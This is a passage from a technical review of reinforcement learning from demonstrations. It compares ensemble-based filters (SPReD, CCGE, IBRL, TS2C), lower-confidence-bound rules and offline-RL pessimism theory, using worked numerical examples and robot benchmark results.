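and SPReD-P leaves out the last term. In A that hardly matters, because the covariance is 0.25. In B it is 9.8, which cancels nearly all of the two variances. The gaps in B have a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the formula gives a weight below one in a million. Five critics can't justify that much confidence, but even an allowance for the small sample leaves the weight at about 0.005.

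SPReD-E also measures the spread of each action separately. If the two actions' scores are swapped, so that the demonstration leads by 1, SPReD-E's weights are 0.22 in state A and 0.02 in state B. The weight in A is fairly high because the interquartile range ignores the outlying scores of critics 4 and 5, which are the reason for doubt in that state.

Zhu and colleagues tested two alternatives to their normal approximation on a pick-and-place task. One matched critics at random and counted how often the demonstrated action scored higher. The other compared every score for *d* with every score for *a*. The normal approximation did better than both. However, neither alternative keeps a critic's two scores together. Comparing critic 1's score for *d* with critic 4's score for *a* loses the covariance, just as the formula does.

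The shared target may make this less of a problem for SPReD than the example suggests. When all critics learn from the same estimate of the next state, the shifts that move both of a critic's scores together should be smaller, though differences in the critics' initial network parameters can still cause them. But the shared target also keeps uncertainty about the next state out of the spread, so the spread is probably too small, which would push SPReD's weights further from 0.5 than the evidence warrants. Separate targets would make the spread reflect that uncertainty better, but would also make it more important to compare the scores within each critic.

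### Whether smooth weights reduce variance

Zhu and colleagues also argue that smooth weights make training steadier. Their Lemma 5.1 states that the gradient of the imitation loss varies less from batch to batch with smooth weights than with binary ones. The lemma fails when every demonstration scores worse than the policy's action. The binary weights are then all 0, so the imitation gradient is always 0 and has no variance. SPReD-P gives such demonstrations weights like 0.33 and 0.41, so its gradient depends on which ones the algorithm draws.

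The proof, in their Appendix B, gets around this by treating the binary weight as a random draw that equals 1 with probability p, even after the critics' scores are known. Under that assumption,

Var(binary) = Var(smooth) + E[g² · p(1 − p)]

where g is the gradient for one demonstration, and the smooth weight always has the lower variance. But a Q-filter on the ensemble mean makes no random draw. Once the scores are known, its weight is fixed, and the proof itself starts by stating that the ensemble's statistics determine both weights.

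The assumption fits the original Q-filter somewhat better. If its single critic's scores were random draws from the distributions that the ensemble estimates, the demonstrated action would score higher with probability p. The lemma would then describe the benefit of replacing one noisy critic with an ensemble, not the benefit of replacing a hard switch with a smooth weight. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma doesn't cover SPReD-E.

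They also measured the variance of the policy's updates on the pushing task and found it lower with each of their two weights than with binary filtering. This supports the claim better than the lemma does, though it comes from one task. Low variance isn't a merit in itself, since a method that never imitates has an imitation gradient with zero variance.

### Results on eight robot tasks

The main experiments cover eight simulated tasks, five with a robot arm and three with a robot hand. The agent receives feedback only on whether it has reached the goal. Zhu and colleagues gave each learner 100 demonstrations, or 1,000 for stacking three blocks, and ran each method with five random seeds. The closest competing methods are a Q-filter that compares the means of ten critics and RLPD, an earlier method that also trains ten critics and draws equally from demonstrations and the agent's own experience.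 The table shows success rates after one million steps, or ten million for stacking.

| Task | Demonstrations | Ensemble-mean Q-filter | RLPD | SPReD-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.20 | 0.880 | 0.968 | 0.984 |
| Slide | 0.53 | 0.104 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| Pick and place | 0.49 | 0.688 | 0.640 | 0.888 |
| Stack two blocks | 1.00 | 0.144 | 0.064 | 0.920 |
| Stack three blocks | 1.00 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.384 |
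| Rotate a block | 0.86 | 0.856 | 0.016 | 0.832 |
| Rotate an egg | 0.39 | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.160 |
| Rotate a pen | 0.37 | 0.264 | 0.000 | 0.288 |

The clearest gain is on stacking two blocks, where SPReD-P also reached 0.840. Zhu and colleagues claim a fourteenfold improvement, the ratio of 0.920 to RLPD's 0.064. The improvement is still very large, about sixfold, over the ensemble-mean Q-filter, which was the stronger competing method on that task at 0.144.

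On several other tasks the gain is small or absent. Each figure in the table comes from 125 attempts, in five runs of 25. SPReD-E led RLPD by two attempts on pushing and the ensemble-mean Q-filter by three on rotating a pen, but it trailed that filter by three on rotating a block. Zhu and colleagues also tested five simulated walking and running robots with dense rewards, which give the agent feedback at every step. After 200,000 steps, SPReD-P scored higher than the ensemble-mean Q-filter on two of the five, and the filter scored higher than both SPReD variants on the other three. The researchers report that SPReD did best on these tasks later in training.

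Given the same critics and policy, SPReD-E never imitates the demonstrator more than the ensemble-mean Q-filter does, and it usually imitates much less. Its weight is 0 wherever the filter's is 0, and at most 1 wherever the filter's is 1. Its gains therefore can't come from greater caution about departing from the demonstrator. They may come from smoother changes in the weight or from weaker imitation. Testing an ensemble-mean Q-filter with a smaller λ₂ would help to separate these explanations, but Zhu and colleagues do not report such a test.

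Experiments on the pick-and-place task separated the effect of the weights from that of the number of critics. Going from two critics to ten raised SPReD-P's success rate only from 78% to 83%, but raised SPReD-E's from 15.2% to 88.8%. SPReD-E's two-critic mean of 15.2% and standard deviation of 30.4 percentage points match one run that reached 76% and four that never succeeded. SPReD-E divides by an interquartile range, which is very noisy when calculated from two numbers. On the egg task, both variants improved with more critics up to about ten, and 20 or 30 added little.

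SPReD-P's lead over the Q-filter with so few critics doesn't show that a smooth weight has to depend on uncertainty, because the comparison includes no smooth weight with a fixed scale. Evidence from another setting suggests a fixed scale would at least be hard to choose. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, compared nine versions of a weight that grows exponentially with an action's estimated lead. On a hopping robot, changing the scaling constant from 3 to 10 in one version cut the score from 3,622 to 26, and the ranking of the versions varied by task. Dividing the lead by the ensemble's spread automatically adjusts the scale to the size of the rewards, which may be much of what the ensemble contributes to SPReD-E. Zhu and colleagues found that the best α also varies by task, but that the choice does not matter much.

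The weights did move in the right direction when the demonstrations were bad. In the test with 99 random demonstrations that misled the Q-filter, the SPReD-P weights first clustered around 0.5, began to separate after about a million steps, and mostly ended near 0. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the weight on an inferior demonstration goes to 0, but the proof assumes that the critics' means converge to the true values and that their spread vanishes. It therefore gives no guarantee while the critics are still wrong.

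They also compared the ensemble with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of a network and running it many times. With dropout, SPReD-P reached a success rate of 0.600 on the pick-and-place task, against 0.832 with the ensemble, and training took 20.3 hours instead of 2.6. Running the ten critics in parallel made the ensemble almost as fast as the standard algorithm, which uses two critics.

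### Uncertainty as a reason to follow the demonstrator

SPReD learns from stored demonstrations. In *Some Supervision Required*, Tai, Terry and colleagues (2022) propose CCGE, a method for an agent that can query a demonstrator, which they call an oracle, in any state. Their rule adds the uncertainty to each estimate instead of subtracting it:

Q_UB(s, *a*) = Q(s, *a*) + E(s, *a*)

where E is the estimated epistemic uncertainty. The agent then calculates

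k = (Q_UB(s, *d*) − Q_UB(s, *a*)) / Q(s, *a*)

and imitates the oracle if k is at least a constant λ. Otherwise it trains its policy on the critic as usual. While training, the agent can also carry out the oracle's action under the same condition, so it sees the result at once. At test time it acts alone. The uncertainty comes either from the variance between two critics or from a separate estimate of the critic's own prediction error, and Tai and colleagues report that both worked equally well.

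They describe the method as following the oracle when uncertainty is high, but the choice depends on which action is uncertain. Suppose *d* has a mean of 10 and an uncertainty of 3, while *a* has a mean of 11 and an uncertainty of 0.5. The upper bounds are 13 and 11.5, k is 0.14, and with λ = 0.1 the agent follows the oracle. If the uncertainties are swapped, the bounds are 10.5 and 14, and the agent follows its own policy. In state A, with the standard deviation as the uncertainty, the bounds are 10.7 for *d* and 13.2 for *a*. The agent takes its own action there because the critics' estimates of its value vary widely.

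The rule makes sense for exploration because the agent tries the oracle's suggestions until it knows how good they are, then tries its own. But it does the opposite of what is needed to prevent harmful actions, because uncertainty about the learner's action makes the rule more likely to choose it.

Dividing by Q(s, *a*) also causes a problem when values are negative, as they are when every step gives a reward of −1 until the task is done. If the Q-value is −9 and the oracle's upper bound is 2 higher, k is −0.22, so the agent ignores the better suggestion. If the oracle's bound is 2 lower, k is +0.22 and the agent imitates the oracle. The formula as written therefore needs positive values. Tai and colleagues report better sample efficiency and final performance on some robotics benchmarks, and results competitive with similar methods when rewards are sparse.

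### A confidence test that changed little

Confidence tests don't always help. Grigsby and Qi trained policies to imitate only the recorded actions that the critics rated better than the current policy. Their datasets were mostly poor, with up to 65 bad steps for every expert one. Most of the estimated advantages over the current policy were close to zero, so noise often decided whether an action passed. They therefore replaced the binary filter with a statistical test. The algorithm estimated each recorded action's advantage several times, did the same for actions from the current policy, and approved the recorded action only if a paired t-test showed it was better. They tightened the required confidence during training, from accepting everything to a 5% significance level.

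The test made the share of approved actions change more smoothly during training, but final performance only matched the binary filter's. An ensemble of classifiers that voted on whether each lead was positive also did no better than Grigsby and Qi's best method. Grigsby and Qi suggest that the tasks were too simple to show differences between the methods, since a method tended either to do very well or to fail.

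Three features of the set-up probably contributed. First, repeated estimates with the same critics seem to differ only in the actions sampled from the policy, so the t-test measures sampling noise and can give high confidence in a comparison that the critics get wrong. Second, an action with a lead near zero is about as good as the alternative, so the sign of the estimate is least reliable where a mistake matters least. Third, the policy trained only by imitation, with no separate push towards untried actions that the critics overrate, which is where a confidence test would help most.

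Changing how actions were sampled did help. Grigsby and Qi drew recorded actions more often if they had shown a large lead the last time the critics scored them, then applied the binary filter again, so a noisy action had to pass twice. A worse action that passes one test 36% of the time, as in the earlier Q-filter example, would pass two independent tests only 13% of the time, though two scores from the same slowly changing critics are far from independent. On the noisiest dataset for a walking robot, the average return rose from 502 to 828 out of 1,000. On a reaching task where nearly all the data were already good, it fell from 451 to 137, with very large variation between runs.

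## Lower confidence bounds on the learner's improvement

An agent can also use the spread of its critics to set a bar for the learner's action to clear. It reduces an estimate by a multiple of its uncertainty, which gives a lower confidence bound (LCB):

LCB(s, x) = Q̄(s, x) − κ · σ(s, x)

Here x is any action, Q̄ is the mean of the critics' scores for it, σ is their standard deviation, and κ is a constant that sets how cautious the agent is. With κ = 0, the bound equals the mean. Otherwise, it lies further below the mean where the critics disagree more.

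### The ensemble minimum as a rough bound

Many algorithms use the lowest of the critics' scores instead. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, point out that this is roughly an LCB in which the number of critics sets κ. If N critics' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is about

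m − σ · Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function and π is the number 3.14. The implied κ is 0.6 for two critics, 1.2 for five, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500.

An and colleagues tested the minimum in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try out actions. The minimum lowered the value of random actions much more than the value of recorded ones, as it should. With enough critics, the method beat the best earlier results on several simulated robots, but a hopping robot needed 500 critics to learn stably.

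An and colleagues trace this to the critics' slopes, which are how each critic's score changes as the action changes. Training makes the critics agree on recorded actions. If their slopes are also alike in some direction, they agree on unfamiliar actions in that direction too, and taking the minimum hardly lowers those scores. An and colleagues added a training term that pushes the slopes apart, which cut the number of critics needed to as little as a tenth. A later comparison in *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits this account. On one hopping-robot dataset, the plain minimum scored 40.8 and the version with diversified slopes scored 101.7, on a scale where 100 is about expert level.

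### Three rules that share a name

"Depart when the learner's lower confidence bound is higher" can mean at least three things. The agent can compare the lower bounds of both actions (the two-bounds rule), compare the learner's lower bound with the demonstrator's mean (the bound-against-mean rule), or check whether a lower bound on the gap between the actions is above zero (the difference rule).

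The table applies them with κ = 1 to states A and B from the earlier example and to a new state, C, where *d* has mean 10 and spread 3, and *a* has mean 9 and spread 0.5.

| Rule | The agent departs if | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bounds | LCB(*a*) > LCB(*d*) | 8.8 against 9.3: stays | 7.9 against 6.8: departs | 8.5 against 7: departs |
| Bound against mean | LCB(*a*) > Q̄(*d*) | 8.8 against 10: stays | 7.9 against 10: stays | 8.5 against 10: stays |
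| Difference | mean gap − κ · σ_gap > 0 | −1.15: stays | 0.8: departs | below 0 for any spread: stays |

In state A, all three rules keep the demonstrator's action. In state B, the difference rule chooses the learner's action because the critics' shared disagreement cancels. The two-bounds rule also chooses it, because the disagreement lowers both bounds by about the same amount. The bound-against-mean rule lowers only the learner's score, so it keeps the demonstrator's action despite the improvement.

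The two-bounds rule fails in state C, where the agent departs to an action it rates lower because the rule favours whichever action the agent knows better. If all the data come from the demonstrator, that action is usually *d*, so the rule discourages departure. Once the learner acts for itself, it gathers data about its own action and may hardly try *d*, and the same rule then keeps it from choosing *d*. EDGE, Berthelot and colleagues' method for choosing between a live controller and the learner, compares both actions' bounds.

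The bound-against-mean rule treats the demonstrator's mean as exact. This suits a controller with years of records, but it can make the agent depart too readily. Suppose *d* has a mean of 10 and a spread of 3, and *a* has a mean of 11.5 and a spread of 1. The learner's bound is 10.5, which is above 10, so the agent departs. If the errors are independent, the gap has a spread of about 3.2, and the difference rule's bound is 1.5 − 3.2 = −1.7, so under that rule the agent would stay with *d*. The difference rule is stricter here, but in other cases the bound-against-mean rule is.

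The difference rule is always at least as strict as the two-bounds rule at the same κ. The spread of a difference is never smaller than the difference of the spreads, so

mean gap > κ · σ_gap ≥ κ · (σ_a − σ_d)

and moving terms across gives LCB(*a*) > LCB(*d*). Whenever the difference rule lets the agent depart, the two-bounds rule does too.

The gap matters most when the agent has learned nothing. If five untrained critics return pure noise for both actions, the agent departs half the time under the two-bounds rule, since nothing distinguishes *a* from *d*, but only about 4% of the time under the difference rule with κ = 1, assuming the noise is normally distributed. Only the difference rule and the bound-against-mean rule default to the demonstrator's action. Conservative bandits and SPIBB, which aim to do no worse than a baseline policy, similarly default to the baseline.

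### What κ promises

In statistics, a confidence bound has a stated chance of being right. Suppose an action's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the agent has tried the action n times. Hoeffding's inequality, on which, according to Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, all of supervised learning rests, states that with probability at least 1 − δ

|average − true mean| ≤ √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

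For δ = 0.05, the width is 0.14 after 100 trials and 0.014 after 10,000. The formula needs only the count and the range of the reward. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance v of a single reward, and its width is

√(2v · log(2/δ) / n) + log(2/δ) / 3n

If v = 0.01, the width after 1,000 trials is 0.010, compared with 0.043 under Hoeffding's inequality. The agent can therefore rely on an action with steady rewards after far fewer trials. The agent usually must estimate v from the same trials, which widens the bound somewhat. The first term is 2.7 standard errors of the average, so a multiplier of 2.7 has a definite meaning here.

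An ensemble's κ does not correspond to a known confidence level. A bound with κ = 1 would lie below the true value 84% of the time if the error of the ensemble's mean were normal with standard deviation σ, but σ measures how much the critics differ from one another, which can be very different from the error of their mean. Researchers therefore tune κ like any other setting. Berthelot and colleagues tune it separately for each task, and Wang and colleagues choose it by trying several values on a held-out validation protocol. Tuning partly corrects for a σ that is too large or too small, but an operator with one dataset and no simulator has little to tune κ against.

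Counts have their own problem, which is that a robot almost never meets exactly the same state twice. One remedy, which Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse, describes each state-action pair by a list of numerical features φ and subtracts the penalty

β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where Λ sums φφᵀ over the recorded steps and adds the identity matrix. The penalty is small for pairs whose features resemble those of many recorded steps. If every pair has its own separate feature, it reduces to β / √(n + 1), which is a count again. The catch is that rewards and transitions must really be linear in the features.

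Running a large neural policy can also give a lower bound on its performance with a stated confidence. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026) computes such a bound for each of many sampled tasks and combines them into a guarantee for a new task. In a toy example, 250 tasks with 1,000 runs each gave a guarantee at 99% confidence that was close to the true value. The number of runs depends on the required confidence and doesn't grow with the size of the state. However, the method bounds performance over whole runs of a policy that is already acting, so an agent can't use it to decide whether to try an untested action in a particular state.

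### Many actions, many states, many updates

A bound that fails 5% of the time is a poor guide if the agent consults a million of them and acts on the most attractive. The standard remedy is the union bound. If M bounds must all hold at once with probability 1 − δ, each gets a failure probability of δ/M, which turns log(2/δ) into log(2M/δ). With 100 trials per action and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's width changes as follows:

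| What the bounds must cover | M | Width |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | 0.14 |
| Ten actions | 10 | 0.17 |
| Ten actions in 1,000 states | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| The same over 100 time steps | 1,000,000 | 0.30 |

Requiring a million bounds to hold at once makes each one only about twice as wide as a single bound would be. The bigger problem is that the same dataset has to supply 100 trials for each of them.

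When an agent reuses its data over many updates, the errors in each update are related to the errors in the value function it starts from, because both come from the same data. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by giving each update its own portion of the dataset. Otherwise, their argument would need bounds that hold for every possible value function, which would multiply the penalty by the square root of the number of states, or about 32 for 1,000 states.

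Few deep-learning methods adjust κ for the number of comparisons, although they make many. Wang and colleagues' method samples 1,024 candidate actions in each state and carries out the one with the best score. They note that with more candidates, at least one is more likely to have a spuriously high score. Suppose every candidate is truly worse than *d* by half a standard deviation of its estimated gap, and the errors are independent and normal. Under the difference rule with κ = 1, a single candidate passes 7% of the time, but at least one of ten passes 50% of the time. To reduce the chance that any candidate passes to 7%, κ would have to be about 2 for ten candidates and 3.3 for 1,024.

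Wang and colleagues partly deal with this by adding a second term to the score that favours actions common in the data. A learner that proposes only one action per state is also affected, because that action was already selected for its high critic score from a large, uncounted set of alternatives.

### Why pessimism works with a fixed dataset

The theory of offline learning mostly concerns the two-bounds rule extended to all the available actions, so that the agent takes the action with the highest lower bound. This is usually called *pessimism*. Rashidinejad and colleagues begin with a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and one step. The best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The data consist almost entirely of the best action. If one of the other actions appears once and happens to give 1, an agent that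 chooses the action with the highest average reward picks it. They prove that this agent's expected loss can stay at nearly 0.3 however much data it has, even if over 90% of the records show the best action.

The penalty for an action with n records is √(log(2|A|/δ) / 2n), where |A| is the number of actions. With ten actions, 1,000 records and δ = 0.001, a lucky action with a single record of reward 1 has a bound of 1 − 2.2 = −1.2. The best action's bound is about 0.5 − 0.07 = 0.43, so the agent picks the best action.

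The general argument takes one line. Write â for the chosen action, *a*\* for the best one, r for true values and b for penalties. If all the bounds hold,

r(â) ≥ LCB(â) ≥ LCB(*a*\*) ≥ r(*a*\*) − 2b(*a*\*)

The agent chooses the action â with the highest lower bound, and the true value of â is at least that bound. The estimate for the best action *a*\* is at most b(*a*\*) below its true value, and its lower bound subtracts b(*a*\*) again. The agent therefore loses at most 2b(*a*\*) by choosing â instead of *a*\*, however uncertain the estimates for the other actions are. An agent that chooses the action with the highest average is exposed to uncertainty about every action, because chance may have inflated any of the averages.

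The same argument works with the demonstrated action in place of the best one, and the loss compared with *d* is then at most 2b(*d*). This bound is small if the agent knows *d* well, but it isn't small in state C. If the spreads there are valid bounds, *d* may be worth 13 and *a* only 8.5, so departing could lose 4.5. The standard theory of pessimism therefore protects an agent against actions that it overrates, but against leaving a good demonstrator only where the agent has plenty of data about that demonstrator.

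### Coverage, rates and when copying does as well

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure the quality of a dataset by a number C\*. It is the smallest number such that, for every state-action pair the best policy visits, the pair's share of the data is at least 1/C\* times its share of the best policy's visits. If the best policy produced the data, C\* = 1. If half the records in a bandit show the best action, C\* = 2. The data need not cover other policies' actions, which is why Jiang and Xie call this kind of condition single-policy coverage, as opposed to all-policy coverage.

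The table gives their results for N recorded steps and S states, omitting constants and logarithms. The loss is how far the agent falls short of the best policy.

| Problem | Loss of the LCB agent | Copying the most frequent recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| One state, C\* below 2 | √(C\*/N) | loss shrinks exponentially with N |
| One state, C\* of 2 or more | √(C\*/N) | no guarantee |
| Several states, one step | √(S(C\* − 1)/N) + S/N | can lose C\* − 1, however large N is |
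| Many steps, C\* within about 1/N of 1 | S / ((1 − γ)⁴N) | loss of order 1/N with expert data |
| Many steps, larger C\* | √(SC\* / ((1 − γ)⁵N)) | no guarantee |

With one state and mostly good data, copying easily outperforms the LCB agent. If C\* = 1.5, the best action makes up at least two thirds of the records on average, and after 100 records the expected loss from copying the most frequent action is below 0.003 for rewards between 0 and 1. The guaranteed bound on the LCB agent's loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

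With several states the ranking changes, because a dataset can have C\* = 1.5 overall and still contain mostly bad actions in some states. Copying the majority then picks bad actions in those states however large the dataset is, and its loss can stay as high as 0.5. The LCB agent's loss goes to zero as the dataset grows, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, up to logarithms, no method can do better in the worst case, whatever C\* is. Without needing to know C\*, the agent reduces its loss as 1/N when the data are close to expert, which is as fast as imitation, and the rate slows smoothly to 1/√N as the data get worse.

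Problems with many steps are less settled. The guarantee matches the best possible rate at both ends of the range of C\*, except for factors of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Rashidinejad and colleagues think Bernstein penalties would remove those factors. In the middle range, where the data are nearly but not quite expert, their upper bound depends on C\* and their lower bound on C\* − 1. They conjecture that the method is optimal there too, but have confirmed this only for a three-step example.

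They also prove that no single penalty is best for both good and bad data in the one-state problem. A very large penalty makes the agent pick the action with the most records, regardless of its rewards, and a zero penalty makes it pick the action with the best average. As κ varies, the two-bounds rule ranges from imitation to the point-estimate filter. The best κ depends on C\*, which the agent usually doesn't know.

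The constants in the proofs push the agent a long way towards imitation. For problems with many steps, the penalty is

b = √(L/n) / (1 − γ), with L = 2000 · log(2(T + 1)S|A|/δ)

where T is the number of updates. With 1,000 states, ten actions, γ = 0.99 and a million recorded steps, L is about 62,000. A state-action pair needs that many records before its penalty drops below 100, the largest possible value, and the average pair has 100 records. Every lower bound is then negative. The algorithm updates its policy only when the bound improves on a starting value of zero, so it keeps its starting policy, which takes the most frequent recorded action. The factor of 2,000 is there for the proof, and a practical version would use a much smaller one. Still, this algorithm's default is to copy the data.

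### Pessimism without a coverage assumption

Jin and colleagues assume less about the data. They require only that the records come from the real environment. Whoever collected them may have chosen actions in any way, even in response to earlier results. Their algorithm handles tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and works backwards from the last one:

1. It estimates each action's value as its reward plus the estimated value of the next state, which is zero after the last step.
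2. It subtracts a penalty Γ that depends on the step, the state and the action.
3. It cuts the result off below at zero and above at the largest possible remaining reward.
4. It picks the action with the highest result, and this result becomes the state's value for the step before.

Γ has to be large enough that, with high probability, it exceeds the error of the estimate in step 1 for all states, actions and steps at once. The loss is then at most

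2 · Σₕ E\*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)]

where E\* is the average over the runs of the best policy. Again, only uncertainty along the best policy's path matters.

Jin and colleagues split the loss of any offline method into three parts: optimisation error, intrinsic uncertainty (the data contain too little information about the best policy) and spurious correlation (the policy picks actions because their estimates happen to be too high). Pessimism removes spurious correlation, and taking the highest-scoring action removes optimisation error. No method can remove intrinsic uncertainty, and in the linear case their bound matches the best achievable one up to factors of the horizon H and the number of features.

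Although the bound requires no coverage assumption, how well the agent learns still depends on the data. If the records miss the best policy's path, Γ is large there and the bound may exceed the largest possible loss, in which case it guarantees nothing. If the records cover the path, the loss shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded runs. Rashidinejad and colleagues assume a degree of coverage and get explicit rates, including the faster 1/N near expert data, while the bound of Jin and colleagues depends on coverage through Γ.

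Both results limit what can be learned from demonstrations. If the demonstrator always takes *d* in some state, no amount of demonstration data covers a policy that takes *a* there. C\* is then infinite if *a* is the best action, and Γ for *a* stays large unless similar steps elsewhere supply the information. A pessimistic agent can therefore provably improve on a demonstrator only where the demonstrator varied its behaviour or where other data supply the missing information. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that the agent avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high. In the terms used here, it accepts missed improvements.

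### Later results

Later work extends the guarantee to other objectives. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) covers tasks that run indefinitely without discounting. It proves that, when the bounds hold, the algorithm's estimate never exceeds the true value of the policy it returns. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) replaces expected reward with measures of risk and computes one lower bound for each policy as a whole. The loss again depends only on how precisely the best policy can be evaluated from the data.

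A penalty for straying from a reference policy can speed up learning. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) studies an objective that subtracts such a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the reward. It reports earlier work in which a pessimistic agent's loss shrinks as 1/n with n records, requiring only that the records cover the best policy. An agent that follows its estimates without pessimism also achieves a 1/n rate, but with a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker. These losses count the penalty as part of the objective, so a 1/n rate doesn't mean that the agent finds the highest-reward action that fast.

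Pessimism can also go wrong in how the agent turns bounds into a decision. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) criticises what it calls value-centric pessimism. In its usual form, the agent picks the plausible value function with the lowest overall value and acts as if it were true. Suppose one plausible value function assigns 10 to *a* and 9.9 to *d*, and another assigns 9.5 to *a* and 10.5 to *d*. The highest value is 10 under the first and 10.5 under the second, so the agent assumes the first, takes *a*, and may lose 1. If it instead compares the worst case of each action, 9.5 for *a* and 9.9 for *d*, it takes *d* and risks only 0.1. The agent therefore has to apply its caution to each action or policy, not just to its estimate of the state as a whole.

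The methods people use only loosely follow the theory. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes taking the minimum of two critics as a common practical form of pessimism, and notes that conservative Q-learning, another popular form, omits the high-probability error region that the analysed algorithm requires. It also suggests that pessimism helps in practice for another reason, which is that overestimated values can make a network's parameters explode and leave it unable to keep learning. Normalising the network's internal features or periodically resetting its parameters may prevent this without pessimism.

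## Choosing step by step between a live expert and the learner

A controller still in service, or a policy trained to imitate recorded demonstrations, can propose an action in every state the agent reaches. Researchers usually call such a live demonstrator an expert or a teacher. At each step the agent takes either the expert's action *d* or its own action *a*, and observes the result of only that action.

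### Taking whichever action scores higher

In *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (IBRL), Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023) use the Q-filter's comparison to choose actions.

1. A separate imitation policy learns from the demonstrations and stays fixed afterwards.
2. In each state, the imitation policy proposes *d* and the learner proposes *a*. The critic scores both, and the agent carries out the one with the higher score.
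3. The critic's training target for a recorded step is r + γ · max[Q(s′, *d*′), Q(s′, *a*′)], where *d*′ and *a*′ are the two proposals in the next state. The critic therefore estimates the value of always picking the higher-scoring proposal.
4. The learner's policy moves towards actions that the critic scores highly, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The imitation policy never enters the learner's loss, so nobody has to set an imitation weight or decide when to reduce it. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends IBRL to cooperating agents, notes the drawback that the agent still needs the critic and the imitation policy after training, because it continues to choose between two proposals.

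Hu and colleagues tested IBRL on six simulated and three real robot tasks that give a reward only on success. On the hardest simulated task, it performed nearly twice as well as the next best method. On a real cloth-hanging task, it performed 2.4 times as well as the next best reinforcement learning method, and the older methods still did no better than plain imitation after two hours of training.

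IBRL compares two point estimates, so it can make the same errors as the Q-filter. The agent carries out the action it picks, so it can correct the critic's score when the critic overrates *a*, but not when the critic underrates it.

Taking the maximum in the training target also inflates value estimates. If both proposals are worth 10 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate averages 10.56, and training passes the excess back to earlier states. Hu and colleagues built IBRL on TD3, which offsets some of this by using the lower of two critics' scores.

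Shen and Sloth (2025), in *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace IBRL's failures to states that the demonstrations don't cover. The critic has no data on the expert's action in those states and may score it below a learner's action that it overrates. To fix this, they compare the critic's mean score for the expert's actions in demonstrated states with its mean score for the learner's actions in states from the agent's own experience. The expert acts if its mean is higher.

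The critic's scores are more reliable in demonstrated states, so the expert's average stays steady. But the expert's and learner's averages cover different states, so a learner whose recent experience lies mostly near the goal, where all values are high, can win the comparison with a worse action. Shen and Sloth also acknowledge that the agent may keep choosing the same bad expert action in unfamiliar states, because the expert's average comes from a fixed set of demonstrations. They tested the method on two simulated tasks with two random seeds each, then deployed a policy on a real wheel loader.

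### A tolerance and a limit on variance

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, use two thresholds. In their method, TS2C, the expert (their "teacher") acts if either

mean[Q(s, *d*) − Q(s, *a*)] > ε₁ or Var[Q(s, *a*)] > ε₂

and the learner acts otherwise. The mean and variance are over an ensemble of ten critics, with ε₁ = 1.2 and ε₂ = 2.5 in their driving experiments.

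When the critics agree, the threshold ε₁ lets the learner act even if its action looks slightly worse than the teacher's. When they disagree about the learner's action *a*, the threshold ε₂ gives control to the teacher even if *a* looks much better.

The tolerance is needed partly because the critics estimate the value of taking an action once and then letting the teacher act. Suppose the teacher always stays behind a slow car, while the learner tries to overtake. If the learner pulls out for one step and the teacher then steers back, the agent gains nothing and may lose a little. With no tolerance, the teacher would take over at that first step and the agent would never finish overtaking.

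Xue and colleagues train the learner in two stages. For 50,000 warm-up steps, the teacher acts with random noise added to its actions, so the ensemble also learns from some actions other than *d*. Then the agent starts using the rule to choose between the two proposals, and the learner trains on everything the agent does, with its own critic. A penalty on the step before each takeover trains the learner to avoid situations in which the teacher takes over.

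In states A and B of the five-critic example, *a* scores 1 higher than *d* on average, so the teacher would not act under the tolerance alone. With a variance limit of 4, the teacher still acts in both states, because the sample variance of the scores for *a* is 4.6 in A and 9.6 in B. That is reasonable in A, where the critics disagree about which action is better. In B, they all favour *a* by about 1, but the rule misses the improvement because it measures the spread of the scores for *a* and not the spread of the gap between *a* and *d*.

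The published training loss raises a further doubt about the variance, because it moves only the average of the ten critics towards the target. If the code does the same, two critics that start 3 apart on some action can stay about 3 apart however often the agent tries it. The variance would then mostly reflect the random starting weights, an extreme case of the calibration problem that affects all ensembles.

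### What the tolerance guarantees

Xue and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 bounds how much the combination of teacher and learner can lose compared with the teacher alone:

J(mixed) ≥ J(teacher) − (1 − β) · ε / (1 − γ)

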